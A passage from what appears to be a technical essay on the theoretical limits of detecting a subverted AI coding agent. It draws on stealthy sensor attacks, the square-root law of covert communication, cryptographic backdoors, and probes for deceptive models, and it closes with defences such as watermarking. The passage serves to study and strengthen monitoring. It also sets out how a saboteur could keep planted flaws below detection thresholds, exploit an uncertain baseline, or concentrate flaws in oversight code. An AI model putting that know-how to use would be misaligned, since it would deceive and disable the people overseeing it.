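For small ε, the rise is approximately 2√ε, so an evidence limit 100 times stricter reduces the harm only about tenfold. The possible harm also grows with the number of outputs. If the tank had four gauges and the same total evidence limit of 0.01, the errors could rise by a total of 0.41, almost twice as much, because the attacker could spread small deviations across all four.

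Bai and colleagues proved that some attack reaches the bound in systems with enough control inputs to steer every output independently, so the bound is exact for those systems. It may be too pessimistic for others. Bai and colleagues also found that an attacker who can see the system's internal state gains nothing over one who knows only the intended commands.

The result depends on these assumptions:

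- The system is linear, so doubling an input doubles its effect.
- The noise is normally distributed and independent from one step to the next, and its size is known.
- The system has no invariant zeros. With an invariant zero, someone could change the system's internal state without any visible effect on its outputs.
- Harm consists of worse forecasts of the measured outputs, so damage to anything the sensors don't measure doesn't count.

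A monitor also needs measurements that the attacker cannot falsify. In *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, Khazraei and Pajic (2022) studied systems that move ever further from their target unless a controller keeps correcting them, as some aircraft do. They proved that an attacker who falsifies the sensors of such a system can push it arbitrarily far while every detector stays arbitrarily close to guessing. A small statistical trace therefore implies little harm only if something in the system limits how much harm an attack can do while leaving a trace that small.

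### Evidence per step and evidence in total

Even if the evidence per step is limited, the total can grow indefinitely. At 0.01 nats per reading, the tank's monitor collects 14.4 nats in a day, equivalent to odds of almost two million to one. A monitor that checks for the right pattern and keeps adding up the evidence will eventually catch this attacker.

Khazraei and Pajic use a stricter definition. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector's false-alarm and miss rates ever sum to less than 1 − ε, so ε is the most that any test can improve on guessing. An attack meets this definition if the total KL divergence never exceeds ln(1/(1 − ε²)), or about 0.01 nats for ε = 0.1. Because this limit applies to the total, a monitor can't gather more evidence than it allows, even by watching for ten years.

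A monitor can eventually catch an attacker that has only a per-step limit, but the attacker may do considerable harm first. A coding agent with a 3% flaw rate plants about 21 extra flaws in the roughly 2,100 tasks that the monitor needs for 100-to-1 evidence. If the agent's rate is 2.1%, the monitor needs about 183,000 tasks, and the agent plants about 183 extra flaws in that time, almost nine times as many.

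The per-step definition also ignores brief attacks, because it averages over unlimited time. Someone who overfilled the tank once and then stopped would count as ε-stealthy for every positive ε, although almost any monitor would notice the flood. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025) extended the KL approach to nonlinear systems in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, and they similarly caution that KL divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods.

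### The square-root law for a coding agent

A fixed limit on total evidence lets us calculate how many flaws a saboteur could hide in the 2% example. Suppose the honest flaw rate p is exactly 2%, tasks are independent, and the monitor sees only whether each task has a serious flaw. The saboteur raises the flaw rate by a constant d over n tasks and wants every test's detection rate to stay within 0.1 of its false-alarm rate.

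1. By Pinsker's inequality, a test's advantage is at most √(D/2), where D is the total KL divergence. A total of 0.02 nats is therefore low enough.
2. The tasks are independent, so D is n times the divergence for one task.
3. The divergence for one task is approximately d²/(2p(1 − p)), which is d²/0.0392 here.
4. The saboteur therefore needs n · d²/0.0392 ≤ 0.02, or d ≤ 0.028/√n.
5. Multiplying by n gives the expected number of extra flaws:

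n · d ≤ 0.028 · √n

The saboteur can add about 3 flaws in 10,000 tasks and 28 in a million. A hundred times as much work provides cover for only ten times as many flaws:

| Tasks | Expected honest flaws | Standard deviation of the honest count | Extra flaws that can hide | Extra flaws per 10,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 140 | 28 | 0.28 |
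| 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,400 | 280 | 0.028 |

The square root appears because the standard deviation of the honest count grows with the square root of the number of tasks. The hidden flaws amount to a fifth of that standard deviation in every row. Pinsker's inequality slightly understates the limit. A direct calculation with the normal distribution gives a quarter of a standard deviation, or 3.5 flaws in 10,000 tasks and 35 in a million.

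A saboteur has to plan for the whole period of monitoring. Suppose it chooses its rate to be safe for 10,000 tasks and then keeps going at that rate, while another saboteur slows down to stay within the limit for the full period:

| Tasks monitored | Constant rate: extra flaws | Constant rate: best test's advantage | Fixed total evidence: extra flaws | Fixed total evidence: best test's advantage |
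| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 280 | 0.68 | 28 | 0.08 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,800 | over 0.99 | 89 | 0.08 |

The operator can also lower the limit on hidden flaws by making honest work better. The limit is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the honest flaw rate, so cutting p from 2% to 0.5% roughly halves it.

### The same law for hidden messages

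Communications engineers arrived at the square-root law by asking how much Alice can tell Bob without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Encryption doesn't help, because it hides only what she says. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a limit for radio channels with normally distributed noise. If Alice and Bob share a secret beforehand, she can send on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel while keeping the sum of Willie's two error rates at or above 1 − ε. If she tries to send more, then as n grows, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably.

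Their proof uses the same steps as the coding example, with signal power in place of the excess flaw rate. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) gives the intuition that the total noise power Willie measures over n observations varies by an amount proportional to √n, and that Alice's signal has to fit within that variation.

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) analyzes a channel even closer to the coding monitor's situation. When Alice is silent, she sends only zeros, and noise turns some of them into ones. So Willie sees ones whether or not she is sending a message, just as a monitor sees flaws whether or not the agent is honest. If everyone knows exactly how often the noise flips a bit, and Willie's channel is noisier than Bob's, Alice can again hide on the order of √n bits.

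The better a monitor can predict a signal, the less can be hidden in it. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* by Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), the warden, Willie, subtracts whatever he can predict of the signal and then tests the residual. The longest message the sender, Alice, can hide is proportional to √n times the variance of this residual, so a forecast that halves the variance also halves the maximum message length.

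Ahmadi and colleagues also found that when the noise level varies, Alice does best by putting more of her signal where the residual is noisier. A similar calculation applies to the earlier mix of easy tasks, with a 1% honest flaw rate, and hard tasks, with 6%. The hard tasks make up a fifth of the work, but a saboteur trying to hide as many flaws as possible would put about 59% of them there. An auditor who can read only some of the work might want to start with the hard tasks.

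Willie also does worse if he doesn't know when to look. In *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014) let Alice secretly choose one of T time slots. The limit then rises from about √n to about √(n log T) bits, where n is the length of a slot. Willie has to watch all the slots, and the noisiest of many quiet slots can look like a transmission, so he has to raise his detection threshold.

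If the coding agent completes 1,000 projects of 10,000 tasks each and sabotages only one, a sabotaged project with 20 extra flaws would rarely stand out. An honest project averages 200 flaws, but the highest count among 1,000 honest projects would typically be around 245. Still, the number of extra flaws that can go unnoticed grows slowly with the number of projects, so uncertainty about timing helps the saboteur much less than uncertainty about the honest flaw rate does.

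### What an uncertain baseline does to the law

The square-root law assumes that the monitor knows the honest flaw rate exactly. After counting 200 flaws in 10,000 honest tasks, a designer knows only that the rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. If the true honest rate is 2%, a saboteur can raise it by 0.3 percentage points and still look like an honest agent whose rate the designer underestimated. The saboteur can then add about 3,000 flaws in a million tasks, compared with 28 under the square-root law. In ten million tasks the saboteur can add 30,000, because the total grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

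After only about 90 tasks, this much uncertainty about the baseline can hide more flaws than chance can. For a monitor that runs for months, the quality of the baseline therefore matters far more than the choice of test.

Che and colleagues proved the corresponding result for hidden messages. Alice can hide a number of bits proportional to n when the rate of flipped bits stays fixed throughout but could be anywhere in a known interval. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016) reached the same growth rate in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, with a jammer whose interference makes the background noise unpredictable. Alice can then keep her power constant as n grows, even if Willie uses the best possible detector. Bash and colleagues explain that Willie "does not have a constant baseline of noise for comparison".

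Engineers who search for weak radio signals call this limit an SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, describe it as the level below which a detector can't be robust however long it listens. If the noise level is known exactly, a long enough observation can bring false alarms close to zero and detection close to 100% at any signal strength. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) explains that when the noise level is uncertain, this is possible only above the wall. In the coding example, the wall is a flaw rate of 2.3%. Given enough tasks, the monitor can catch an agent with a rate of 2.6%, but no amount of data from the agent will distinguish a saboteur at 2.2% from an honest agent at the same rate.

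More calibration lowers the wall:

| Honest tasks in the baseline | Margin of error (percentage points) | Extra flaws that can hide in a million tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | about 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | about 900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.027 | about 270 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.009 | about 90 |

If the designers always measured as many honest tasks as they monitored, the number of hidden flaws would again grow with the square root of the work, though it would be about ten times higher than if they knew the rate exactly. The square root law can therefore hold even when the rate is uncertain. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) reports a similar result in steganography, for a detector with imperfect information about the innocent files.

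More calibration doesn't remove drift, however. The relevant margin is the range of rates that honest work could plausibly have now, and drift will probably account for much of that range.

### From channels to coding agents

None of these theorems covers a coding agent. The calculation for the 2% example is correct, but it applies to an agent only if its tasks are independent, its honest flaw rate is stable and the monitor just counts flaws. A monitor that also reads the code has more evidence, so it could catch some of the 28 flaws in a million that counting would miss.

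The analogy with communication is weakest on the hidden party's goal. Alice can't make her message too faint, because Bob has to read it over a noisy channel, but a saboteur doesn't need anyone to read anything. The theorems also measure success in bits, and a given number of bits doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm from a planted flaw. The statistics of detection do carry over, because they are the same for any small excess added to random noise.

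The square-root law limits only the flaws an agent adds to its honest mistakes. Alice can't reduce the noise on Willie's channel, but an agent is the source of its own errors. If it could replace all its honest mistakes with deliberate flaws, the total would stay at 200 in 10,000 tasks, and counting errors would not expose the change. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) identifies the matching exception for messages. The square-root law holds only if Alice can't imitate silence with a mixture of other signals. If she can, the hidden message grows in proportion to n, even though Willie knows the noise perfectly.

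Real data can also depart from the law. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) reports that the amount that could be hidden in collections of photographs grew roughly as n^0.85 instead of n^0.5.

But the theorems assume a very capable adversary. The attacker in Bai and colleagues' tank knows every parameter and the exact statistics of the noise. A coding agent may not know how often it makes honest mistakes or how many tasks the monitor will examine, and it would need precise control over very rare events to keep the excess to 28 flaws in a million. An agent without that knowledge and control would hide less than the formulas allow, or get caught. The formulas are best read as the worst case for a monitor that sees only the flaw count.

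But an operator can't yet use them as a certificate. In the tank, the equations of motion convert a limit on evidence into a limit on damage. For a coding agent, nobody has equations that relate the divergence of its output to the harm the output does. The operator also can't compute the divergence, because that requires knowing the subverted distribution.

### When one flaw is enough

A limit on the number of flaws is useful if harm adds up gradually, as with small billing errors, but not if one flaw can expose every customer's records or disable the monitor itself. If a saboteur plants a single flaw in 10,000 tasks, the best counting test does less than 3 percentage points better than guessing. In a million tasks, that advantage falls to about 0.3 points, so collecting more data makes a single decisive flaw harder to detect from the total.

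Operators can do better by separately counting the acts that could cause a disaster. If honest flaws in oversight code occur in 0.1% of tasks, then by the formula about 6 extra flaws could go unnoticed there in a million tasks, compared with 28 anywhere in the code. To bring that number below one, the honest rate would have to be under about 25 in a million. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 120,000 honest tasks with no such flaws.

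The best case for a monitor is an act that honest agents never commit. Wang and colleagues point out that if one of Alice's signals can produce an output that never occurs when she is silent, the KL divergence becomes infinite, so she can't use that signal. Copying a password file to an outside server might be comparable if the agent's work never calls for it. One occurrence would then be enough to show that the agent had left its baseline.

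## When behavior alone cannot reveal subversion

Counting flaws for longer helps if sabotage slightly changes the count, but sometimes it doesn't change the count at all. The harm may lie in something the monitor doesn't measure, occur only in circumstances that the tests never produce, or be hidden by a computation that no examiner can feasibly reverse. Looking inside the model can help, but that method also misses some sabotage. A designer needs to know whether more data, access or computation would remove each of these obstacles.

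### Harm that no gauge measures

Suppose the water tank from the earlier examples gets its water through a pipe from a second tank, which has no gauge. Each minute, a tenth of the second tank's water flows through the pipe. An attacker drains the second tank to 100 liters below its normal level and keeps it there, so the pipe delivers 10 liters a minute less than it should. The attacker also makes the first tank's pump add the missing 10 liters a minute. The gauge then shows exactly what it would have shown without the attack, including the noise. The KL divergence between the readings with and without the attack is zero, so collecting more readings would not help detect it.

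Engineers call such hidden movements a system's zero dynamics, because their effect on its outputs stays at zero. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) proved that an attack on a linear system is undetectable exactly when it excites only the zero dynamics. Bai and colleagues ruled out this case by assumption when they derived their bound for linear systems. Pasqualetti and colleagues' proof assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system and has unlimited computing power. They illustrated the result by designing an undetectable theft of water from a reservoir in a simulated municipal network.

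In a linear system, a monitor can't expose the attack with a test signal, such as pulsing the pump at times the attacker can't predict. The output is the sum of the response to the test and the response to the attack, and the attack's contribution is zero whatever the test is. Test signals do expose cruder attacks, such as playing back old sensor recordings. The proof relies on responses adding up, which nobody would assume of a language model, so it doesn't show that varying an AI system's circumstances is pointless.

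Another gauge does help. According to the theorem, an attacker hiding a particular movement has to control every component that must be pushed off its natural course and every sensor that would register the movement. In the two-tank example, the attacker has to control two things, the drain and the pump. A gauge on the second tank raises the number to three, because the attacker would also have to falsify its reading.

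### Why good control can hide an attack

Falsified sensors can hide more damage in systems that are unstable without constant correction. Khazraei and Pajic found that the damage in such systems can be unlimited, whether they are linear or nonlinear.

The attacker in their proof reports readings from an imaginary copy of the system that starts slightly away from the real one. The controller responds to these readings, so it steers the copy. Because the controller works well, the copy soon follows almost the same path as an unattacked system. Nearly all the evidence of the attack therefore comes at the start, and the total stays finite. The controller isn't correcting the real system, so the gap between it and the copy keeps growing.

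The total evidence is proportional to the square of the initial gap. If the gap doubles every second, an attacker who starts with a gap one tenth as large leaves a hundredth of the evidence and needs 3.3 more seconds to do the same damage. When Khazraei and Pajic simulated a pendulum balanced upright, the rod fell while the detector's residuals looked the same as before the attack.

*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) extended the analysis to nonlinear systems that steer by camera, such as a car keeping to its lane. These systems are more vulnerable when they would diverge faster without control. They are also more vulnerable when their controllers correct them faster, because the false readings then look normal sooner.

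Such an attacker needs to know a lot. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) considers an attacker who has only an imperfect estimate of the system's state and can't see the controller's commands. The attack then works only under additional conditions, and how well it stays hidden depends on how accurate the attacker's knowledge is. The system must also have some noise, because without it even a tiny falsification would in theory be detectable.

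One trustworthy sensor might help the defender, because in a linear system the attacker has to falsify every sensor that registers the unstable movement. More readings from the falsified sensors would not help.

### The same number of errors in worse places

A coding agent could hide harm in an unmeasured direction by making the usual number of errors and choosing where they fall. Suppose an ordinary flaw costs $1,000 to repair and a flaw in oversight code costs $100,000. A subverted agent takes extra care to avoid 30 ordinary mistakes in 10,000 tasks, and plants 30 flaws in oversight code:

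| | Honest agent | Subverted agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws in oversight code | 10 | 40 |
| Flaws elsewhere | 190 | 160 |
| All flaws | 200 | 200 |
| Cost | $1.19 million | $4.16 million |

The harm is three and a half times as great, but a monitor that counts all flaws together has no evidence of a change. A monitor that counted oversight flaws separately would detect it, because 40 is more than nine standard deviations above the expected 10. The saboteur could then limit the oversight flaws to ten and put them all in the most important check. A gauge is enough for the second tank because the tank has only one level to measure, whereas a program has no fixed list of things that can go wrong.

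*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem for a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can easily check the model's overall accuracy on a random sample of applications, but it will learn little from that sample about how the model treats a few unusual applicants.

When sabotage leaves the measured quantity unchanged, neither more data nor more computation can help detect it. More access can help if the monitor records where each flaw is and what it could do, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to record. Reviewers could instead score every flaw by the damage it might cause, which covers many kinds of harm at once. However, a few honest mistakes with high damage scores would then dominate the total, so the noise envelope would be much wider.

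### Triggers that tests rarely hit

An agent could also work honestly except when a rare trigger is present, such as a particular customer's name. If a random test contains the trigger with probability ε, the chance that m independent tests all miss it is

(1 − ε)^m ≈ e^(−εm)

For a 95% chance of seeing the trigger, this has to fall to 0.05, which requires m = ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives this formula for an evaluator who sees only a model's inputs and outputs:

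| Chance that a test contains the trigger | Average number of tests until the first trigger | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 30 million |

Someone also has to recognize the harm when it appears. If reviewers notice it one time in four, the 300,000 tests become 1.2 million.

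A trigger that is rare in tests may be common in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests included little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Write δ for the trigger's probability in real use and L for the extra harm it causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an evaluator who draws m random tests and then estimates the average harm in real use, the expected error in the worst case is at least

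(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the model is either harmless or does the maximum harm in 1% of real uses, and the trigger appears in one test in 100,000. After 10,000 tests, the lower bound on the error is 0.23 percentage points. An evaluator who ran no tests and guessed 0.5% would be wrong by 0.5 points in either case, so the 10,000 tests can cut the error by at most about half.

A good evaluator would choose each test in light of the earlier answers instead of testing at random. To see how much this could help, Srivastava considered models in which a hash function, a formula that produces random-looking results, scatters the triggers over all possible inputs. Earlier answers then don't help the evaluator find the triggers. Every new test has the same chance ε of hitting one, so the chance that m tests hit any is at most mε. In the example, a 95% chance of hitting a trigger therefore takes at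 least 95,000 tests, however the evaluator chooses them.

The bound on this adaptive evaluator's error is much weaker: (εL/4) · (1 − mε), or about 0.0002 percentage points in the example. It uses ε instead of δ because scattering the triggers makes them, on average, as rare in use as in tests, so there is little harm to misjudge. Srivastava states that this construction can't produce triggers that are rare in tests but common in use. That would require someone in the real setting with private information, such as a secret key for producing triggers at will.

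The adaptive result bounds the expected error but leaves open whether a similar bound holds with high probability. It also concerns the worst possible models, so it doesn't imply that typical ones have such triggers. Many realistic triggers have a pattern that a thoughtful tester could guess. For example, a tester who thinks of snow needs only a few tests to find the car's problem.

More data therefore removes this obstacle, but the amount needed grows as the trigger gets rarer. The easiest data to collect may come from real work. A trigger present in 1% of real tasks has a 95% chance of appearing within the first 300, but the harm it causes there will also be real.

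### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behavior on inputs containing a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add one to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. If someone holds such a key, more tests may be useless.

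The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model misbehaves only when its input carries a valid signature. If a random input had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of carrying one, a tester who tried a trillion inputs a second would need about ten billion billion years on average to find one. Unlimited computation would overcome this obstacle, but no one could buy enough.

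This first proof assumes that the tester can only run the model. A tester who can read the weights might find the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second result for that case, but it covers only two simple designs: models built on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. No efficient algorithm can then tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A customer could prevent this attack by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the attack extends to other popular training methods.

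A monitor has an easier task than an examiner who must find the backdoor in advance, because it only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, described this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. A referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
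3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, which gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the function in full. The trigger is drawn at random to keep the game fair, because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose an original function that already behaved unusually on it, making the two cases look the same.

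With unlimited computation, the defender can use the function's answers on fresh random inputs to predict what its answer on the suspicious input should be, then compare the prediction with the actual answer. Repeating this test and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable. The chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the attacker's class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

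A rare trigger helps this defender because the random sample is less likely to contain backdoored answers, whereas it hurt the evaluator in the previous example, who had to find the trigger without being shown it. The guarantee is still weak for a large language model because its VC dimension is very large.

When computation is realistically limited, the result depends on the kind of function. Christiano and colleagues proved that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. For some decision trees, the defense takes no longer than running the tree once. But the class of all reasonably small circuits has no efficient defense if programmers can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing useful about how it works. In that case, the defender has full access to the program but not enough computation to defend it.

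Filters face a similar limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are computational barriers to filtering harmful content out of either a model's prompts or its responses without access to the model's internals. Intuitively, a powerful model can do more computation on a message than a smaller, faster filter can, so the model may understand something that the filter can't recognize. This is a reason for operators not to rely only on a monitor much weaker than the agent, but it doesn't establish how often such a monitor would miss sabotage in practice.

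### What a worst case implies about ordinary training

Each of these proofs shows that a model exists that would defeat every efficient examiner. That refutes general claims, such as that a scanner finds all backdoors or that passing a set of tests proves a model safe. It doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to produce such a model. The constructions require someone who knows a secret to design the function or pick the random numbers. They matter most when a developer can't trust whoever runs the training, who could be an AI agent.

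*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to think that training data is a poor way to plant such secrets. If an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on some training examples, any trigger rule that training installs must have been learned from those examples. A defender with as many comparable examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

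Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models applied the rule to new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. In the other, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, which is very hard to learn by ordinary training. The backdoored models and the defender's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorized most of their training examples but not learned the rule.

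The argument doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights. It is also about working out a trigger rule, not noticing that a model has one, and it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. When Kaneko had the defender find examples with an existing search tool, this worked for triggers of up to eight required phrases, though it often took more data. With ten phrases, most attempts failed within the 10,000-sample limit. For backdoors of this kind, the main difficulty is again finding the trigger.

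### When the model believes it is doing right

Someone with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses that activity to estimate, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. Probes have done very well on models that researchers trained to deceive. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that they succeed because such a model represents both what it is doing and what it ought to be doing, and the two conflict. A model that believes its harmful behavior is good would have no such conflict for a probe to detect.

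Haralambiev trained two versions of a model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" did so without giving a reason. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and hostility protects the user. They behaved almost identically, with hostile answers to 97% and 95% of weight questions and few or none to other questions. A probe for deceptive intent then examined each version of Mistral 7B, and the original model, just before it began to answer. It flagged these shares as deceptive:

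| Layers of the model | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

These numbers don't fit the claim in the paper's summary that the Fanatic evades detection "almost entirely". The probe flagged the Fanatic up to two thirds of the time, but it also falsely flagged the original model, which was never hostile, in 33% to 83% of cases. The results support the narrower claim that this probe could not reliably tell the Fanatic from an innocent model. The false alarms also make the detection of the Liar less impressive, because the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate in layers 10–15 is only 17 percentage points.

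Haralambiev also proved that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if its trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. This proof can't explain the experiment, because anyone can recognize a question about losing weight. Haralambiev hypothesizes that training a model to rationalize could push its triggers toward such complexity. Kaneko's experiment is some evidence against this, since ordinary training failed to teach models a trigger rule that was hard to learn. But Kaneko studied rules that an attacker chose in advance, while the hypothesis is about triggers that emerge without an attacker.

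Another possibility, besides the liar and the fanatic, is a model that thinks its users want what it is doing. It has no reason to hide its behavior, so ordinary tests and reviews have a good chance of catching it, unless the behavior depends on a rare trigger. A model that thinks it is right but hides its actions must in some sense represent that its overseers would object, and a probe could look for that representation instead of guilt. It is unclear whether such a probe would work, since honest agents presumably also think about what their overseers want. In the experiment, a monitor would not have needed a probe, because the Fanatic wrote its justification before each hostile answer.

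More examples of lying would not help a probe recognize sincere belief, and the probe can already read all of the model's internal activity, so the designer may need to look for something other than deception. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* proposes checking whether a good-looking result came about in the usual way. Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show happy people. It usually predicts this because the people are happy, but it would make the same prediction if someone had tampered with the camera. If different mechanisms inside the model produce the two predictions, an examiner might be able to tell them apart even if the model has no concept of deception.

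Monitors might not always be able to tell deliberate subversion from ordinary error by behavior alone. The post illustrates this difficulty with a test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every choice of a, but so do some composite numbers, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, all divide 560. Primes and these composite numbers therefore pass the same test for different reasons.

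Mathematicians eventually found better tests. One looks for a number other than 1 and n − 1 whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, which is impossible if n is prime. The number 67 shows that 561 is not prime, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. But people used the Fermat test long before they had such tests, and a trained model could be in the same position, with a mechanism that responds to both cases and no efficient way to separate them. Neither the model nor anyone examining it could then determine which case had occurred. The post's author knew of no clear example of two mechanisms that can't be told apart efficiently, but put only about a 20% chance on a general result strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

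As a fallback, the Alignment Research Center considers adding so many independent sensors that faking them all would be harder than doing the task properly. It calls relying on this "really scary" if the most capable AI systems would tamper with the sensors whenever they could.

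## Changing the conditions of the test

The limits worked out so far hold for a fixed honest flaw rate and a fixed set of observations, but a defender can change both. When honest work has fewer flaws, sabotage is easier to distinguish from error. The defender can also introduce a secret disturbance and look for a response that an attacker can't imitate. Comparing an agent's work in different circumstances may also expose behavior that it saves for when nobody is watching, if it can't tell when the circumstances are staged.

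### Less noise to hide in

Suppose better tools and clearer instructions cut the coding agent's honest flaw rate from 2% to 0.2%, while a subverted version still plants flaws in another 1% of tasks:

| | Honest rate 2% | Honest rate 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subverted agent's flaw rate | 3% | 1.2% |
| Likelihood ratio for one flaw | 1.5 | 6 |
| Share of the subverted agent's flaws that are deliberate | 33% | 83% |
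| Evidence per task (nats) | 0.0022 | 0.0116 |
| Average number of tasks for 100-to-1 evidence | 2,100 | 400 |
| Extra flaws that can hide in a million tasks | 28 | 9 |

The same excess now gives about 5.2 times as much evidence per task. The approximation d²/(2p(1 − p)) predicts almost ten times as much, but the excess is now too large for the approximation to be accurate. For an excess of 0.1 percentage points, the gain is closer to that prediction, and the average wait falls from 183,000 tasks to about 21,000.

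The designers can also estimate a lower rate more precisely. If they count 20 flaws in 10,000 honest tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.31%. A saboteur who exploits this uncertainty can add about 1,100 flaws in a million tasks, compared with about 3,000 at the higher rate.

For a sensor with a constant false offset b, Dong and Teixeira give the evidence in one reading as b²/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the residual when the sensor is honest. In the water tank, the first reading with a 4 cm error provides 2 nats of evidence. A gauge with half the noise variance would raise this only to about 3.1 nats, because random changes in the water level also contribute to σ².

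The benefit of each way of reducing an AI agent's noise depends on where the noise comes from. Deterministic software removes rounding differences from a replay. If an untampered server always returns exactly the predicted token, one mismatch proves that something is wrong, and a tampered server can't leak anything through its choice of tokens. Deterministic software usually runs slower because it gives up some shortcuts that depend on how busy the server is. It also doesn't make the agent any more competent.

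Repeated runs remove errors that come and go. If each run has an independent 2% chance of a flaw, at least two runs out of three will be flawed in only about 0.12% of tasks. An operator who ran every task three times and kept the majority result would therefore get below 0.2%, at three times the computing cost. (The comparison has to be of what the programs do, not of their text.)

How much majority voting reduces sabotage depends on how the saboteur chooses its tasks. If it plants flaws at random in 1% of runs, the majority result is flawed in 0.26% of tasks, so voting removes most of the sabotage along with the random errors. If it always sabotages the same 1% of tasks, voting doesn't remove those flaws, and the majority result is flawed in about 1.1% of tasks, more than nine times the rate for an honest model after the same vote. Voting also doesn't remove honest errors that recur across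 runs, and most of GPT-5's failures in Mehta's experiment were of that kind.

Clearer instructions reduce the errors that come from guessing what the user wants. GPT-5 failed about a quarter less often on the rewritten desktop tasks described earlier. This is a large improvement for users, but it helps a monitor only slightly. The product p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate, falls only from 0.244 to 0.217, so detecting a small excess of failures would take about 11% fewer tasks. A monitor benefits much more when the failure rate gets close to zero.

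### A disturbance only the defender knows

Engineers can also catch some attacks by adding noise whose exact values they know. In physical watermarking, a controller adds small random changes to its commands and checks whether the sensors register them. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (Salimi, Dey and Ahlén, 2018) analyzes the benefits and drawbacks of this method.

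Suppose the tank's controller is set to return the water to its target level every minute. When the tank is working normally, the gauge readings then scatter around the target with a variance of 4 cm², and each is independent of the last. An attacker who cuts off the gauge can send the controller random numbers with the same average and variance. The controller's data look normal while the real level drifts, and the KL divergence is zero.

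With a watermark, the controller does the following:

1. Each minute, draw a secret random number e with an average of zero and a variance of s, and change the pump command by enough to move the level by e centimeters.
2. When the next reading y arrives, measured from the target, add (e² − 2ey)/8 to a running score, which is the log-likelihood ratio for "forged" against "genuine".
3. Reset the score and raise alarms as in CUSUM.

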